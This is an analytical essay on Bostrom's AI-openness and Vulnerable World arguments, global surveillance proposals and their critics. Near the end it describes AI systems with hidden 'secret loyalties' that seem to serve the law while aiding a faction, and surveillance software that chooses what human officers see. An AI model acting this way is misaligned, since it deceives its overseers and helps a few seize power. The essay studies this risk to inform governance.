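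Such a promise matters because openness can also reduce enmity. In the 2013 model, the leader's safety is its lead divided by enmity (Δ/e) when capabilities are public. If openness cuts the lead from 0.4 to 0.2 and enmity from 1 to 0.5, the leader's safety stays at 0.4. Bostrom recognized both effects but concluded that, on balance, a closer race would probably increase existential risk.

Gan (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about complete openness in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. If every laboratory published its findings on AI capabilities at once, none could get ahead, so none would gain by hurrying. They would all slow to the pace they would have chosen together. In the 2013 model, by contrast, equally capable teams take no precautions because a team can still pull ahead by skipping them.

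The disagreement is therefore about whether a team can keep an advantage for itself. Gan acknowledges that real releases come late, that laboratories keep some research private, and that the model omits foreign rivals. Partial openness may narrow the gap between competitors but still leave them a reason to race. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that firms are more likely to release AI too early when their technologies are similar, though they may also hold back to learn from a rival's mistakes.

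### Open-weight models in late 2026

The debate is now mostly about open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who downloads the weights can run and retrain the model, but can't tell from them how the developer made it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at 16 notable open releases and found that none included the training data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Publishing weights therefore helps rivals build the next model less than the full openness Bostrom had in mind would, but it gives everyone a finished system.

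Open models are close behind the best proprietary ones. Raschka (2026) reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Mozilla, which campaigns for open AI, put the typical gap at about four months in September. The gap is larger for some dangerous skills, including cybersecurity, which Barry measured in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

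If a leading company paused for Bostrom's six months, an open model 93 days behind could catch up about halfway through. The company's real lead may be longer, since these figures compare released models and companies keep stronger ones in-house. Its nearest competitors are other closed models. The top four models in Mozilla's September ranking were closed, and the next four were open. Keeping their weights private has not given any of the leading companies a comfortable lead, and they are now in the tight race that Bostrom feared. Their earlier habit of publishing research may have contributed to it.

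Fudenberg and Koh report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in September 2026 and that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon agreed. Later that month six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord on safety audits, but it does not limit the speed of development. Gan's model suggests why a company might not slow down alone. It assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe when three laboratories race. If one of them cuts its research almost to nothing, the risk falls only to 57 percent, whereas a rule binding all three would cut it to 6 percent. These numbers are illustrative, and the difference between 57 and 6 is more informative than either figure.

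Supporters of openness worry more about who will control AI. In *Clopen AI*, a response to an early version of Bostrom's paper, Krakovna (2016) wrote that many people were justifiably afraid of a few people building AGI and determining its values. Elon Musk gave a similar reason for founding OpenAI, saying that if everyone had AI, no small group could dominate the rest. Mozilla gives examples of people who already benefit from owning their models, such as a New Zealand broadcaster building speech models for Māori, a language with almost no commercial market.

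Bostrom pointed out, though, that free models don't spread power evenly, because when everyone has the same algorithms, computing power matters more, and the rich have more of it. He also doubted that many AIs would keep each other in check, because systems built from the same code could share the same flaw. Secrecy has political drawbacks too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race will encourage it and make public debate about the dangers harder.

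Bostrom thought outside scrutiny could correct a bias in how developers judge their own models. Developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about performance, because a weak model soon fails its tests while an unsafe one may seem fine for a long time. He also thought outsiders might care more about safety than the company's own staff, who have more to gain from a powerful product.

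Access to weights also makes more kinds of safety research possible. Outsiders can examine a model's internal workings, or retrain it to see whether its safeguards survive. A company could give selected researchers this access without publishing the weights, but it would then be choosing its own critics. If it publishes the weights, it no longer controls who studies the model, but it can't take them back if researchers find something dangerous.

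Older models may be good enough for much of this work. A company that released its weights after a year's delay would give outsiders a real system to study without giving up its current lead. But the older weights would not help them find a flaw that first appears in the newest model.

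## The vulnerable world hypothesis: the argument of the 2019 paper

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. The balls can't be put back because humanity can't take back an invention. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been gray (moderately harmful or mixed). Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom attributes this to luck, since people have not been especially careful.

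*Vulnerable world hypothesis*, an entry in the EA Forum's wiki, identifies an early version of the paper's worry in a speech Bertrand Russell gave to the House of Lords in 1945, after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Russell asked whether a scientific society could go on existing or must inevitably destroy itself.

Bostrom's main thought experiment starts with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. An atomic bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and some glass had been enough. Szilard could not have persuaded his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them the secret. If the government had closed every physics department, the dismissed physicists would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out.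 After the first cities had been destroyed, governments might have confiscated glass and batteries and executed anyone who kept them. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, people fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build a bomb any more.

### The exact claim

The hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More precisely, if technological development continues, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless it "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

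- Limited preventive policing: states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes.
- Limited global governance: countries have no reliable way to solve problems that require them all to cooperate, especially when vital security interests are at stake.
- Diverse motives: people and states have the usual human range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at a high cost to themselves.

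Devastation means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. In a world of eight billion, 15 percent is 1.2 billion people. That share is more than double the share killed by the two world wars and the 1918 flu combined. Bostrom set the threshold below extinction, so someone can accept the hypothesis and still expect humanity to survive. He did this because he wanted to know what would justify drastic political changes, and even people who distrust surveillance might accept much more of it to prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region.

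Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, and says only that it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. The hypothesis doesn't imply that civilization is doomed, because people might leave the default condition in time or invent a defense that ends the danger.

### Four types of vulnerability

Easy nukes are a type-1 vulnerability, in which individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction. In a type-2a vulnerability, the danger comes from a few powerful actors. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". During the Cold War, missile submarines let each superpower hit back after a surprise attack, so neither had much to gain from attacking first. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, the side that struck first might have come through fairly well, and each side would have been afraid to wait. Bostrom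 gives this scenario some historical basis by quoting a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, who said that the Americans at one time knew exactly where the Soviet submarines were.

The example of Type 2b is "worse global warming", in which the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, so that temperatures are on course to rise by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C. No single driver or farmer could devastate civilization, but billions of people would each gain a little by adding to the problem.

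Type 0 covers accidents. In the "surprising strangelets" scenario, a physics experiment starts a process that converts the whole planet into an exotic form of matter. Physicists have calculated that the chance is negligible, but calculations can be wrong. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 6 because scientists had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. Bostrom thinks it lucky that the mistake was in the yield calculation and not in an earlier team's calculation that an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere.

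| Type | Who causes the devastation | Why they do it | Would coordination help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, easy nukes | Individuals or small groups | Unusual motives, such as hatred, delusion or extortion | Only if states use it to stop the attackers, who won't join any agreement |
| 2a, safe first strike | A few powerful actors, usually states | Fear of the others, or gain | Yes, if someone can enforce it |
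| 2b, worse global warming | Very many people | Ordinary gain and convenience | Yes, if someone can enforce it |
| 0, surprising strangelets | Normally responsible people | They expect the benefits to exceed the risk | No, they would go ahead together |

Some accidents belong in type 2a. Suppose the builders of the first atomic bomb had found a 1 percent chance that it would ignite the atmosphere, and needed ten more years to settle the question. They would have wanted to wait, but might have tested it anyway for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first. This disaster would be type 2a rather than type 0 because the two sides could have avoided it by cooperating. Bostrom puts a race to build superintelligence in type 2a for the same reason.

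### Ease and destructiveness

A technology can create a type-1 vulnerability by making moderate harm extremely easy to cause or extreme harm moderately easy to cause. Bostrom imagines a world where five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year. Most cities would probably survive. If the same work produced a germ that could kill billions after a single release, civilization would probably last only a few years.

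Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. One in a million is 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. If each of them has a chance p of carrying out an attack that kills D people, the expected death toll reaches 1.2 billion when

8,000 × p × D = 1.2 billion

so p × D has to reach 150,000. The table shows how many successful attacks this takes, assuming that no two attacks kill the same people.

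| Deaths per attack | Attacks needed | Share of the 8,000 who must succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,200 | 15% |
| 10 million | 120 | 1.5% |
| 100 million | 12 | 0.15% |
| 1 billion | 2 | 0.025% |
| Everyone | 1 | 0.0125% |

The attackers don't have to know about each other. In the easy nukes scenario, no individual could destroy civilization, but hundreds of people might each destroy a city for their own reasons.

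### Restricting technology and changing motives

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe: restricting technology, changing people's motives, much stronger preventive policing, and effective global governance. He thinks the first two would not help much.

Ending all invention everywhere is unrealistic, and Bostrom would count the resulting permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe in itself. Narrower restrictions can make sense. He would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, for example, because slightly cheaper nuclear power is not worth easier access to bombs. Differential technological development can also provide more time, but it doesn't solve the problem if defense remains much harder than attack.

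Changing motives does surprisingly little against type 1. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 percent. Let K be the number of willing people it would take to devastate civilization with some new weapon. Nobody knows K even roughly, so he spreads the probability fairly evenly over its logarithm, much as Cotton-Barratt did with the difficulty of research problems. If there are N willing people, devastation follows whenever K is no greater than N. With a minimum K of 1, halving N reduces the chance of this by a fraction

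ln 2 / ln N

For 8,000 people, the risk is about 8 percent, which is within Bostrom's range. Halving the risk would require reducing the 8,000 to about 90. This result depends on not knowing K, the number of attackers needed to cause devastation. If K were known to be 5,000, halving the 8,000 would prevent devastation completely.

Motives matter more while only a few people can use a technology. If a new biological weapon at first required a specialized laboratory, screening the staff could cut the risk for several years. In type 2a, changing the attitudes of a few governments may be enough, since a first-strike advantage would be much less alarming between countries that trust each other as Finland and Sweden do. Type 2b is harder. Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person a small part of their income but devastates civilization if half of humanity does it. He suspects that a saving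 of less than 1 percent might tempt that many people. If people became altruistic enough to hold out until the saving reached 2 percent, that would help only if the actual saving fell between the old limit and the new one.

Secrecy, control of materials, deterrence and extra caution each work against some dangers, but none works in general. Deterrence, for instance, fails against people who don't mind getting caught. Bostrom concludes that a general solution would need both policing and global governance.

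### Testing the hypothesis and mapping the urn

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen takes the hypothesis seriously but doubts that anyone can test it in the usual way, because it is about all possible technologies, most of which nobody will ever examine. Even if someone invented a cheap device that ended civilization, this would not show that such an end had been almost inevitable. Nielsen proposes a rival "Friendly World Hypothesis", that humanity is extremely unlikely to gain capabilities that make its destruction nearly inevitable, even in the semi-anarchic condition. He thinks many technology enthusiasts assume this without argument.

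To show how hard a vulnerability could be to detect, Nielsen describes a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire, because carbon dioxide puts most fires out. But burning magnesium is hot enough to break carbon dioxide down and release more oxygen, so a spark and a little oxygen might set the whole surface alight. The inhabitants would have no reason to suspect this until they had learned a good deal of chemistry. Nielsen has done only basic checks of the physics, and the example doesn't show how likely such a surprise is on Earth.

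Tabarrok (2022), in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, agrees that statistics can't settle the question until someone draws a black ball or empties the urn. His more important objection is that a ball's color depends on which balls are already out. A good enough vaccine, for example, makes an engineered virus much less dangerous. If every black ball has an antidote, faster invention may be safer because it makes the two more likely to arrive together. Suppose an urn holds ten balls, including one black ball and its antidote. The black ball comes out before its antidote half the time if people draw one ball at a time, but only 28 percent of the time if they draw five at a time.

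But this assumes that every black ball has an antidote, which is a large part of the dispute. Bostrom allows that destruction might keep the advantage even at technological maturity. Antidotes also take time to make and distribute, so a vaccine invented on the same day as a virus would not protect anyone that day.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković criticizes Bostrom for treating invention as essentially random and leaving control until after a dangerous technology appears. He wants researchers to map possible technologies in advance, in something like the "tech tree" of a strategy game, with the dangerous branches marked so that people can avoid them. He says the map doesn't need to be complete, just as a car mechanic can rely on a good mental map of the car without knowing every part in detail.

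However, mechanics learn from cars that have broken down, and nobody has a collection of black balls to study. Nielsen and Tabarrok both stress that the danger of one technology depends on the others around it, so the map would also have to cover combinations. An accurate map of the worst weapons would also be a severe information hazard. A rough map could still help funders see which fields deserve caution without showing anyone how to build the weapons.

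### Is destruction getting easier?

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming more dangerous. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), a response to an early version of Bostrom's paper, he wrote that he had yet to see a data series showing such a trend for guns, bombs, poison, germs or hacking. He quoted Sandberg, who had plotted the lethality of weapons through history. Lethality rose faster and faster up to the hydrogen bomb, but a nuclear weapon was about as lethal per dollar as an AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

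This is good evidence against a gradual slide towards easy mass destruction. It is weaker evidence against a sudden discovery, since a 1932 chart of weapons would have given no sign of the atomic bomb. Past trends may also be a poor guide if AI greatly speeds up invention. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that a technology explosion would significantly raise the yearly risk of global catastrophe for many years, although new technology would also protect people.

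Biology provides the most direct recent evidence. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They attempted tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. About half had only the internet, and the rest could also use leading AI models with their safety classifiers switched off. Five of the 76 people in the internet group completed the core tasks, compared with four of the 77 in the AI group, but the AI group got further on most of the intermediate steps. A later analysis of the pooled results estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

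AI helped more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI models raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The laboratory result may also be out of date. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the 2025 models had often given them wrong advice, so their lack of practical skill was not the only obstacle. Models from 2026 are more accurate. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) adds that the simplest route to misuse takes only basic laboratory skills.

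A success rate of 5 or 6 percent would be high for a type-1 vulnerability, where 0.15 percent is enough if each attack kills 100 million people. But real attackers would also have to find a laboratory, obtain dangerous materials and hide from the police, which the participants in the trial did not have to do.

### The willing destroyers

The figure of 8,000 was calculated as if willingness and ability were unrelated. Dario Amodei thinks people with one have tended to lack the other. He argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a disciplined personality and a promising career to lose, while a disturbed loner who wants to kill lacks the skill. Amodei fears that AI will give the loner the expert's ability. His company's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that AI was perhaps doubling or tripling the chance of success in several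 relevant areas. The laboratory trial is compatible with a doubling, but makes a tripling look unlikely for the tasks it covered.

Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, accept that among eight billion people at least a handful will want to end the world. But they think this would be much harder for an individual than for a group, and the members of a group generally have to share the aim. Few ideologies lead people to want the world to end. Some people believe that a corrupt world must end before a better one can begin, as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo did. Others want to remove humanity for the sake of nature, or might conclude that ending all life is the only way to end suffering. A group's aim also limits the methods it can use. The environmental group RISE wanted to kill nearly everyone and repopulate the Earth with a chosen few, so it had no use for a weapon that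 would leave the planet uninhabitable.

Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that terrorists are extremely unlikely to destroy humanity in the near to medium term. Destroying humanity is much harder than killing 15 percent of it, so their conclusion counts only partly against type 1. Their point about groups will also weaken if AI lets one person do the work of several.

Ćirković objects to treating the apocalyptic residual as a fixed group. He proposes that totalitarian governments and ideologies create many of its members, and names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. She sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. The novel isn't evidence of how common this is. By Bostrom's reasoning, a program to deradicalize such people would also have to reach nearly all of them to halve the risk. Ćirković thinks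 such a program would at least give humanity more time.

Wanting to do something terrible is also different from being willing to spend months on it. Amodei considers this the best objection to his view. Most disturbed people may lack the patience for a biological attack, which could also infect the attacker and doesn't fit the military fantasies many of them have. He would bet against an attack happening immediately once one becomes widely possible, but he expects the danger to add up over millions of people and several years.

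The known cases so far involve people with training. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases in which scientists used Anthropic's Claude chatbot for worrying biological research and the company blocked them. Their research was risky, but that doesn't prove they wanted to kill anyone, and they already had much of the skill that a loner would lack.

If all but eight of the 8,000 were too impatient or incompetent to succeed, each of the eight would have to kill 150 million people to reach Bostrom's threshold. Easily made nuclear weapons would then no longer be enough, but a sufficiently deadly and contagious germ still would be.

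## Mass surveillance and world government as remedies: the dispute over the 2019 paper

Bostrom's general remedy for type-1 dangers is preventive policing, in which a state watches its citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction. If a single germ could kill a billion people, the police would have to stop everyone who was preparing to release it. Ordinary police work is far less reliable than that. If there were 8,000 willing attackers and each successful attack killed 100 million people, 12 successes would devastate civilization, so the police would have to stop more than 99.85 percent of the attackers.

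Policing does much less about type-2a dangers, such as a safe first strike, where the states themselves have reasons to attack. It may even make them worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on governments that were very good at taxing and conscripting their people. The remedy for these dangers is global governance. A world institution could order every country to dismantle its nuclear weapons, then send inspectors to check or keep some weapons itself in case a country cheated.

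Preventing worse global warming, the type-2b example, also requires global governance more than surveillance. Emissions build up slowly, so governments can punish polluters afterwards, and it doesn't matter if a few escape. But some type-2b dangers would need close policing too, such as a mob Bostrom imagines that keeps growing because it kills everyone who refuses to join.

A germ that could kill billions after one release would require both remedies, because every country would have to police its own people and some might refuse. Bostrom compares even an otherwise well-governed country that refused, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates. He thinks the two remedies together would make most vulnerabilities manageable, so people could keep inventing safely, though they would do little about type-0 accidents.

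Bostrom says that the vulnerable world hypothesis gives a reason for much stronger policing and global governance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true.

### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what very intensive surveillance might look like. The name comes from Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where one guard could watch every inmate. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. Software interprets the recordings in real time and alerts a "freedom officer" at a "patriot monitoring station" if it detects something suspicious. The officer can question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send a drone or the police. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until an investigation requires them. Encryption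 offers no protection, because the cameras record whatever people type and read.

Bostrom says in a footnote that he chose the Orwellian name to remind readers of all the ways a government could use such a system. He presents the details only as illustrations and mentions milder versions. In one, the software sends an anonymous clip to 100 random citizens, and the authorities see it only if at least ten of those citizens think it needs investigating. In another, only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" wear tags. Some early readers still worried that journalists would report the vignette as a recommendation.

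Bostrom also considers what frightened governments might do without the Panopticon. He thinks that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would put 800,000 innocent people in prison. Part of the case for the Panopticon is that it could look more humane by comparison.

### What it would cost

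Bostrom writes that if the cost of monitoring one person for a year fell to about $140, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1 percent of world GDP. For the 2019 population of about 7.7 billion, the total would have been about $1.1 trillion. That was about 1.2 percent of world GDP at market exchange rates (roughly $88 trillion) and 0.8 percent at purchasing-power parity (roughly $135 trillion), which allows for lower prices in poorer countries.

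The claim was therefore true only at purchasing-power parity, and the paper doesn't say which measure it uses. Market rates suit cameras and chips, which cost about the same everywhere, while purchasing-power parity suits the wages of local staff. For the claim to be true at market rates, the cost would have had to be below about $114 a person. Because of growth and inflation since then, $140 a person would now be close to 1 percent of world GDP at market rates.

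This discrepancy matters less than the fact that the $140 is an assumption. Bostrom doesn't estimate what the tags, the network and the staff would cost, and the cost depends heavily on how often the software raises false alarms. If it wrongly flagged each of eight billion people once a year, and an officer needed ten minutes to review each alarm, the work would take about 740,000 full-time officers. At $20,000 each, they would cost $15 billion a year. With one false alarm per person per week, it would take 38 million officers and $770 billion a year, more than two-thirds of the budget.

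Bostrom thinks the system, at $140 a person, would probably save money overall, because nearly eliminating many crimes would reduce spending on police, courts and prisons. These savings depend on the system working as described.

### Building it before anyone needs it

Bostrom also argues against waiting for a black ball to appear before acting, because by then it may be too late. A laboratory might publish a paper one week, and a blogger might explain the next week how anyone could use it to kill millions. Governments would then have days or hours to respond, while a reliable surveillance system would take many years to build.

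International agreements are slow too. During the Cold War both superpowers accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, yet after decades of effort they had achieved only limited disarmament, and the world had spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear weapons. In a footnote, Bostrom mentions the more encouraging case of the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But countries might have much stronger reasons to cheat with a black ball than they had with those chemicals.

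As a compromise, Bostrom proposes building the system in advance and leaving most of it switched off. He admits that this would create a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", and quotes the writer Julian Sanchez on cameras in every home that the police may activate only with a warrant. Officials might respect the law for years, but the cameras would still be there when someone worse took power. Bostrom answers that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one begun in a panic. He thinks the protection might be worth it even if the project made totalitarianism more likely overall.

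The operators of a standby system would also need to catch nearly every attacker from the first day, with little chance beforehand to learn what preparations for an attack look like or how often the software is wrong. Testing the system properly would mean watching many people, which the standby arrangement is supposed to avoid. Officials might be unable to explain why they were switching it on, because the explanation could tell people how to make the weapon, and the public would then have to trust them just when their power was growing fastest.

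### The downsides in the paper and the critics' replies

Bostrom himself acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, let an intolerant majority force its views on everyone, and make people bland and guarded. A world government, he writes, could end useful competition between countries, drift away from the public interest, and leave no alternative to learn from if a bad ideology captured it. He also mentions possible benefits, such as less crime, more trust, and an end to wars between states. He does not judge whether the benefits outweigh the dangers, and says that his paper supports only the capacity to stop acts that nearly everyone condemns and to settle disputes that could devastate civilization.

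*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) cites some evidence for the worry that surveillance makes people guarded. Murray and colleagues found self-censorship in several societies and linked it to AI surveillance. This correlation doesn't establish how much of the self-censorship the surveillance caused, because governments that watch people closely often frighten them in other ways too.

An early version of the paper said little about the downsides of stronger governance because they were already well known. Robin Hanson objected in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that anyone who looks for new benefits of stronger governance should look just as hard for new harms. He also worried that "bad cases make bad law", since it is very hard to weigh an extreme, unlikely disaster that would justify more government against one that would justify less. The published paper lists some harms, but most are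 familiar, so the list doesn't fully meet his objection. Hanson thought the priority should be to improve governance so that people could have the benefits without the harms, and he said he had worked on this for decades.

Tabarrok's *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* is more hostile and treats surveillance as Bostrom's cure for everything. One commenter objected that Bostrom's paper discusses the downsides of surveillance and makes the case for it depend on how likely the hypothesis is. Tabarrok answered that even if a deadly engineered virus existed, surveillance would help only if governments used it to stop the virus and did no greater harm with it afterwards. He thought any familiar government was unlikely to meet those conditions. He added that very good vaccines might solve the problem without surveillance. Vaccines work well against some germs, but Bostrom wanted a remedy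 that would also work against threats for which no defense exists, possibly including easily made nuclear weapons.

In *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021), an essay for Current Affairs, the philosopher Émile Torres criticizes the reasoning behind the whole field. The target is longtermism, the view that the very distant future matters most. Torres argues that people who believe the fate of trillions is at stake may use "extraordinary means" against anyone in their way, and quotes Bostrom's calculation that a tiny reduction in existential risk could be worth more than a hundred billion times a billion lives. A planner could use numbers like these to justify nearly any amount of surveillance.

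The 2019 paper doesn't rely on the huge number of people who might live in the future, because its threshold, the death of 15 percent of humanity, is terrible enough without counting them. Counting them can also weigh against surveillance, since a permanent tyranny could mean losing that future too. Torres's warning still applies to anyone who counts future people on only one side of the comparison.

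In *Existential security* (2023), Hobson and Corry call the paper the most dramatic sign that an "uncritical embrace of security logics" may lead to surveillance of the whole planet. They distinguish a threat, which is direct and looming, from a risk, which may be distant and uncertain. Governments usually reserve emergency powers for threats. If they use them against every condition that might make a disaster possible, the emergency could continue indefinitely. Hobson and Corry also ask who would speak for "humanity", and fear that a global security elite would pursue its own interests in everyone's name.

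It is unfair to call Bostrom's paper "uncritical", since it lists its remedies' dangers and refuses to endorse them overall. But the critics ask a good question about who decides, and Bostrom barely answers it. He says that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, it would be enough for one superpower to become so dominant that it could impose its own scheme on all others in an emergency. Other powers would see that dominance coming and might fight to prevent it, so the attempt to end type-2a dangers could produce one. *Democratising Risk* uses the term "response risk" for remedies that do more harm than good, and recommends more democratic judgment about such choices.

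Ćirković, who blames totalitarianism for creating many of the willing destroyers, warns that even well-intentioned surveillance could radicalize more of them. But Bostrom's reasoning about unknown weapons implies that doubling the 8,000 would raise the type-1 risk by only about 8 percent, so a system that stopped most attacks would still be worth having on this count. The objection is stronger if surveillance fails often or if the new recruits include some of the people who run it.

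### Permanent totalitarianism

A worldwide tyranny that never ended would probably count as an existential catastrophe, even if humanity survived. The economist Bryan Caplan wrote on Econlib in 2005 that totalitarianism would be among the most important catastrophic risks if future dictators learned how to stay in power indefinitely. Succession makes this difficult, because a regime lasts only if its next leaders still believe in it. While freer countries exist, the regime must expose its future leaders to outside influences or fall behind its rivals. Caplan concluded that the great political danger was movement towards world government, because a world government would have no rivals.

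The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* adds that people under a world government could no longer escape bad rule by moving to another country. Its author thinks such a government is probably not needed to solve the world's major problems and might make some of them worse.

Hanson fears that such a government would keep humanity on Earth. In *Our Likely Future Filter*, he argues that a stable, restrictive world government is the biggest remaining obstacle to spreading among the stars. Once innovation had run out, it would only need to keep control, not to be flexible or clever. One reader doubted that any government could last the half a billion years for which Earth can still support advanced life. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson sees a problem with his own preference for better governance. He thinks that a world government of any existing kind would probably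 be too incompetent to last, but a more competent one, using the betting markets he favors to choose policies, might last very well and might pursue the wrong goals.

These objections are strongest against the paper's low threshold for devastation. Suppose type-1 weapons have a 10 percent chance of devastating civilization this century, and one in 20 such disasters would do permanent damage. The existential risk is then 0.5 percent. If surveillance eliminated that risk but brought a 1 percent chance of permanent tyranny, the existential risk would double to 1 percent. By maxipok, governments should not build the system, although it would save at least 120 million lives in expectation. If half of the disasters were permanent, the existential risk without surveillance would be 5 percent, and by maxipok governments should build it.

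Nobody knows these numbers, and Bostrom doesn't try to supply them. He is right that a risk of tyranny can't settle the matter on its own. But anyone using his argument to justify a real surveillance program has to show that the disasters it would prevent are worse or more likely than the tyranny it might allow, which the paper doesn't do.

### How AI changes the argument

The Panopticon in Bostrom's vignette depends on AI to watch billions of recordings. AI could also remove some existing limits on governments. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) points out that rulers need soldiers and police, who come from the population and can refuse orders or let a government fall. Automated forces would not have these ties, and a state with good enough prediction could stop protests before they had any effect. Similarly, replacing the Panopticon's freedom officers with software would make the system cheaper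 and keep people from viewing others' private lives, but it would also remove the people who might object to what the system was doing.

AI might solve Caplan's succession problem too. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a regime could store its values in AI systems and copy them, so that its supporters' loyalty never wavered. Very fast growth might also bring about a world government, either because one country became stronger than all the others combined or because the major powers agreed to form one. Its constitution could last for an extremely long time because the government would have no rivals and AI would enforce the constitution, so the wording of the first draft would matter enormously.

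Since Bostrom wrote, researchers have paid more attention to the possibility that a small group could use AI to take power. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that highly advanced AI might let a few people seize power without the widespread cooperation that traditional coups need. It also describes a slower route, in which a government comes to depend on a company's systems for critical operations and the company gains power without planning to. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar have studied AI with secret loyalties, which would appear to serve the law while helping one person or group. According to the summary of their work in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), the leaders of AI projects pose the greatest danger, and a few compromised systems could corrupt an entire AI workforce.

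A surveillance system run by such AI would be more useful to plotters than an army. Vetting the human officers would not help if the software that selected what they saw was loyal to someone else. These arguments concern what future systems could do, and nobody has yet carried out such a coup. They still weaken the 2019 paper's case for building surveillance early, because a system that looked safe with human operators might become unsafe when AI replaced them.

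Advanced AI is also a technology that people want to control. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that racing to superintelligence is likely to go very wrong, since some safety problems may take years or decades to solve and a race would be very hard to halt for that long. Its open questions include how little intervention in other countries would keep the world stable, and it gives AI-enabled surveillance as an example, citing Bostrom's paper. The same part of its agenda includes the question of how to avoid authoritarianism.

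Controlling AI might not require anything like freedom tags, at least at first. The largest training runs need big data centers, and inspectors could watch those without watching everyone. Bostrom's 2026 proposal that the United States and China suspend such runs relies on this kind of inspection. But open models trail the leading ones by only months. If an open model ever let one person cause mass destruction, the only equipment needed would be an ordinary rented computer, and the problem would be type 1. International control of AI therefore works best before the dangerous ability spreads.

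AI could also provide the defense. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests that if an American national project succeeded, it could let superintelligent systems work out how to stabilize the world. They might find a much gentler method than making people wear cameras around their necks. But the project would first have to build a superintelligence that could be trusted with this task, and other countries would have to trust the Americans who controlled it.

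### Surveillance with several keys

The most promising way to limit abuse is what Bostrom calls structured transparency. Several independent parties must give permission before the system can operate, and each official sees only the information needed for a legitimate decision, with names and faces removed where possible. For example, software could search purchases of laboratory equipment for a dangerous combination and reveal a buyer's name only if it found one. Bostrom thinks cryptography and machine learning might make such a system effective and fairly hard to subvert, but he leaves open how likely this is.

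Suppose five custodians each hold a key. Each has a 10 percent chance of agreeing to an abusive search and a 10 percent chance of wrongly blocking an urgent one. If any three keys are enough, an abusive search succeeds 0.9 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent under a single custodian. If all five are required, an abusive search almost never succeeds, but someone blocks an urgent search 41 percent of the time. Vetoes involve the same trade-off in the unilateralist's curse.

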